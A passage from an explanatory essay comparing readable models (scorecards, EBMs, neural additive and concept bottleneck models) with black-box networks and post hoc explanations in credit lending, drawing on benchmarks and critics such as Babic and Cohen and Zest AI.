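| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Credit card defaults | 30,000 | 74.5 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.8 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 79.3 | 79.5 |

Logistic regression trails the neural network by 1.3 to 4.3 points, but the EBM trails it by at most 0.8. The 0.8-point gap is on the German data, where the results are uncertain by about 2 points either way. On the credit card data, for every 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter, the network would put about 4 more in the right order than the EBM, and 43 more than logistic regression.

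These results support Rudin, with some qualifications. Each EBM score comes from combining several fitted EBMs, so a lender using only one might do slightly worse. The combined model stays additive if the lender averages the models' log-odds, but not if it averages their probabilities. The datasets have at most 23 features, far fewer than some lenders use. Erickson and colleagues also split the data at random, so the benchmark doesn't show which models stay accurate when the economy changes.

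Additive models also do badly on some other problems. On a dataset about which drivers accept a coupon, the EBM scored 80.7, compared with 85.2 for TabM. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on interactions among many features. For yes/no outcomes, Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking of the readable methods, and a dataset's characteristics didn't reliably predict which method would do best.

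A lender can also add interactions to a traditional scorecard. Penalized logistic tree regression, introduced in 2022, extracts the effects of decision trees and adds them as terms to a logistic regression. In the loan model, a tree that checks first for a short history and then for high card use would become one extra entry, worth 4 points.

People don't always mean the same thing by "interpretable". *Automating Credit Card Limit Adjustments Using Machine Learning* (2025) compared a neural network with an XGBoost model and recommended XGBoost for its balance of accuracy and interpretability, although the network was 0.68% more accurate. The XGBoost model has ten trees, each up to six levels deep, so it can have up to 640 end points. It may be easier to analyze than the network, but few applicants or bank employees could follow it.

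### Where no readable model competes

People have already named the features in a credit file, but a single pixel in an image has no fixed meaning. Moving a photograph of a house slightly to the left changes almost every input without changing what the picture shows. In text, the word "late" counts against a borrower in "paid late" but not in "never late". A network has to learn useful combinations of pixels or words by itself, and scorecards and additive models are all far less accurate than networks on difficult image and language tasks.

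Whether post hoc explanation is necessary therefore depends on the data and on who is asking:

| Model | Why someone would use a post hoc method |
| --- | --- |
| Scorecard | To rank the reasons, since the formula is already readable |
| Boosted trees or a network, on credit files | Because the lender chose it over a readable model |
| Network that reads images or text | Because no readable model does the job as well |
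| A supplier's secret model | Because the supplier won't reveal it |

A mortgage lender can use a network only to read scanned payslips and leave the decision to a scorecard. If the network extracts "monthly income: $4,200", nobody has to explain how it recognized the digits, because the applicant can compare the figure with the payslip.

### Networks built to be readable

Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues introduced neural additive models in 2020. Each feature has its own small network, and the model adds up their outputs. A small network may contain thousands of weights, but nobody has to interpret them, because the network has only one input and a plot of its output against that input describes it completely. The basic version can't represent the interaction between credit history and card use in the loan model without another small network that takes both as inputs.

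The plots can still hide things. Two features that usually rise together can have large, opposite curves that mostly cancel out, so neither curve makes sense alone. A feature can also be the output of another black box. If a lender buys a credit score and uses it as an input, the plot shows exactly how much the score counted but not how the supplier calculated it.

Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, work on images as well. One part of the network estimates concepts that people have named, and a second part predicts the outcome from those estimates alone. For an X-ray of a knee, the concepts include bone spurs. A doctor who sees that the network got a concept wrong can correct it, and the network then bases its prediction on the corrected value. These models take extra work to build, because developers need training examples labeled with every concept.

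Information can leak through the bottleneck. The first part usually outputs numbers between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, and training can make those numbers carry other information. Suppose a lender's network estimates "irregular income" from bank statements. Two applicants have equally irregular incomes, but the network outputs 0.6 for one and 0.9 for the other because they shop in different places. If the second part multiplies this number by 4, the difference in shopping adds 1.2 points to the second applicant's score. The denial letter would mention only irregular income. In 2021 Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed that such outputs can carry information about the outcome even when the named concepts are unrelated to it.

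Rounding the outputs to 0 or 1 greatly reduces the leak, but it can lower accuracy if the list of concepts omits something important. Some developers then add a channel with no named concepts, so part of the decision can bypass the readable part. Even without leaks, the first part remains a black box. An applicant who asks why the network labelled their income irregular needs an explanation of that step, unless they can check the answer themselves, as with the payslip.

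### Replace, certify or validate

Critics of post hoc explanation differ on what should replace it. Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations*, point to the disagreement between explanation methods and call for neural networks that are readable by design, rather than a return to traditional models. They list five requirements for explanations, including that they be consistent and that people can act on them. One of their two proposed routes is "adaptive routing", in which a network selects which parts to use for each input. For credit files, the TabArena results suggest that additive models already meet most of their five requirements. Their proposal matters more for images and text, where there is much less evidence that it can match ordinary networks.

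Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that post hoc explanations are produced after the fact and are neither unique nor sincere. They call the algorithms that produce them "insincere-by-design", because the reasons given may not be the ones behind the decision. They accept that readable models are sometimes less accurate, particularly in medicine, and think lawmakers should face this trade-off openly. In credit, the trade-off seems small. But a readable model doesn't make explanations unique, since even with the fully readable loan model, the reasons in the letter depend on the reference.

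Afroogh and colleagues would shift effort from explaining complex models to certifying them. Experts would test a model's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes without requiring reasons for them, much as a regulator tests a product. Researchers could still analyze networks technically, as long as nobody presented the analysis as an explanation of the world. Certification could establish how often a lender's model is right, but not why a particular applicant was rejected, which a US lender would still have to explain to the applicant.

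Zest AI defends post hoc methods, provided they have been tested. It points out that lenders use software to find the reasons for a denial even when the model is a simple scorecard. A typical "simple" model has a few dozen features, many of them ratios, and its weights don't show how much each feature matters without information on how applicants differ. FinRegLab adds that developers of traditional models make hidden choices too. They may pick two of four similar measures of a person's credit limits without knowing what risk each one captures, and they seldom document what they left out.

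Zest's test replaces the values of the features behind a stated reason with values from approved borrowers. If the reason is real, the score should improve. This is a sensible check, and FinRegLab and Stanford economists ran similar tests and found that some tools pass and others don't. But in the loan model, both pairs of reasons would pass, since replacing either pair leads to approval. The test can therefore detect a false reason, but it can't show that the lender picked the most useful true one.

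Zest also claims that choosing a more interpretable model "almost always means giving up significant accuracy". The company has an interest in this claim, which holds for logistic regression on most of the TabArena credit data, but not for EBMs. Zest reports that switching to its models has in many cases raised approval rates for Black and Hispanic borrowers by 40% without increasing defaults. That would be an important benefit, but Zest doesn't compare its models with an EBM, and a readable model might have achieved much of the same gain.

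A lender can train an additive model on the same data as its complex model and compare how accurate the two are for its own applicants. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and comparing their performance with that of more complex ones. If the additive model is nearly as accurate, the lender has little reason to use a model that it can explain only afterwards.
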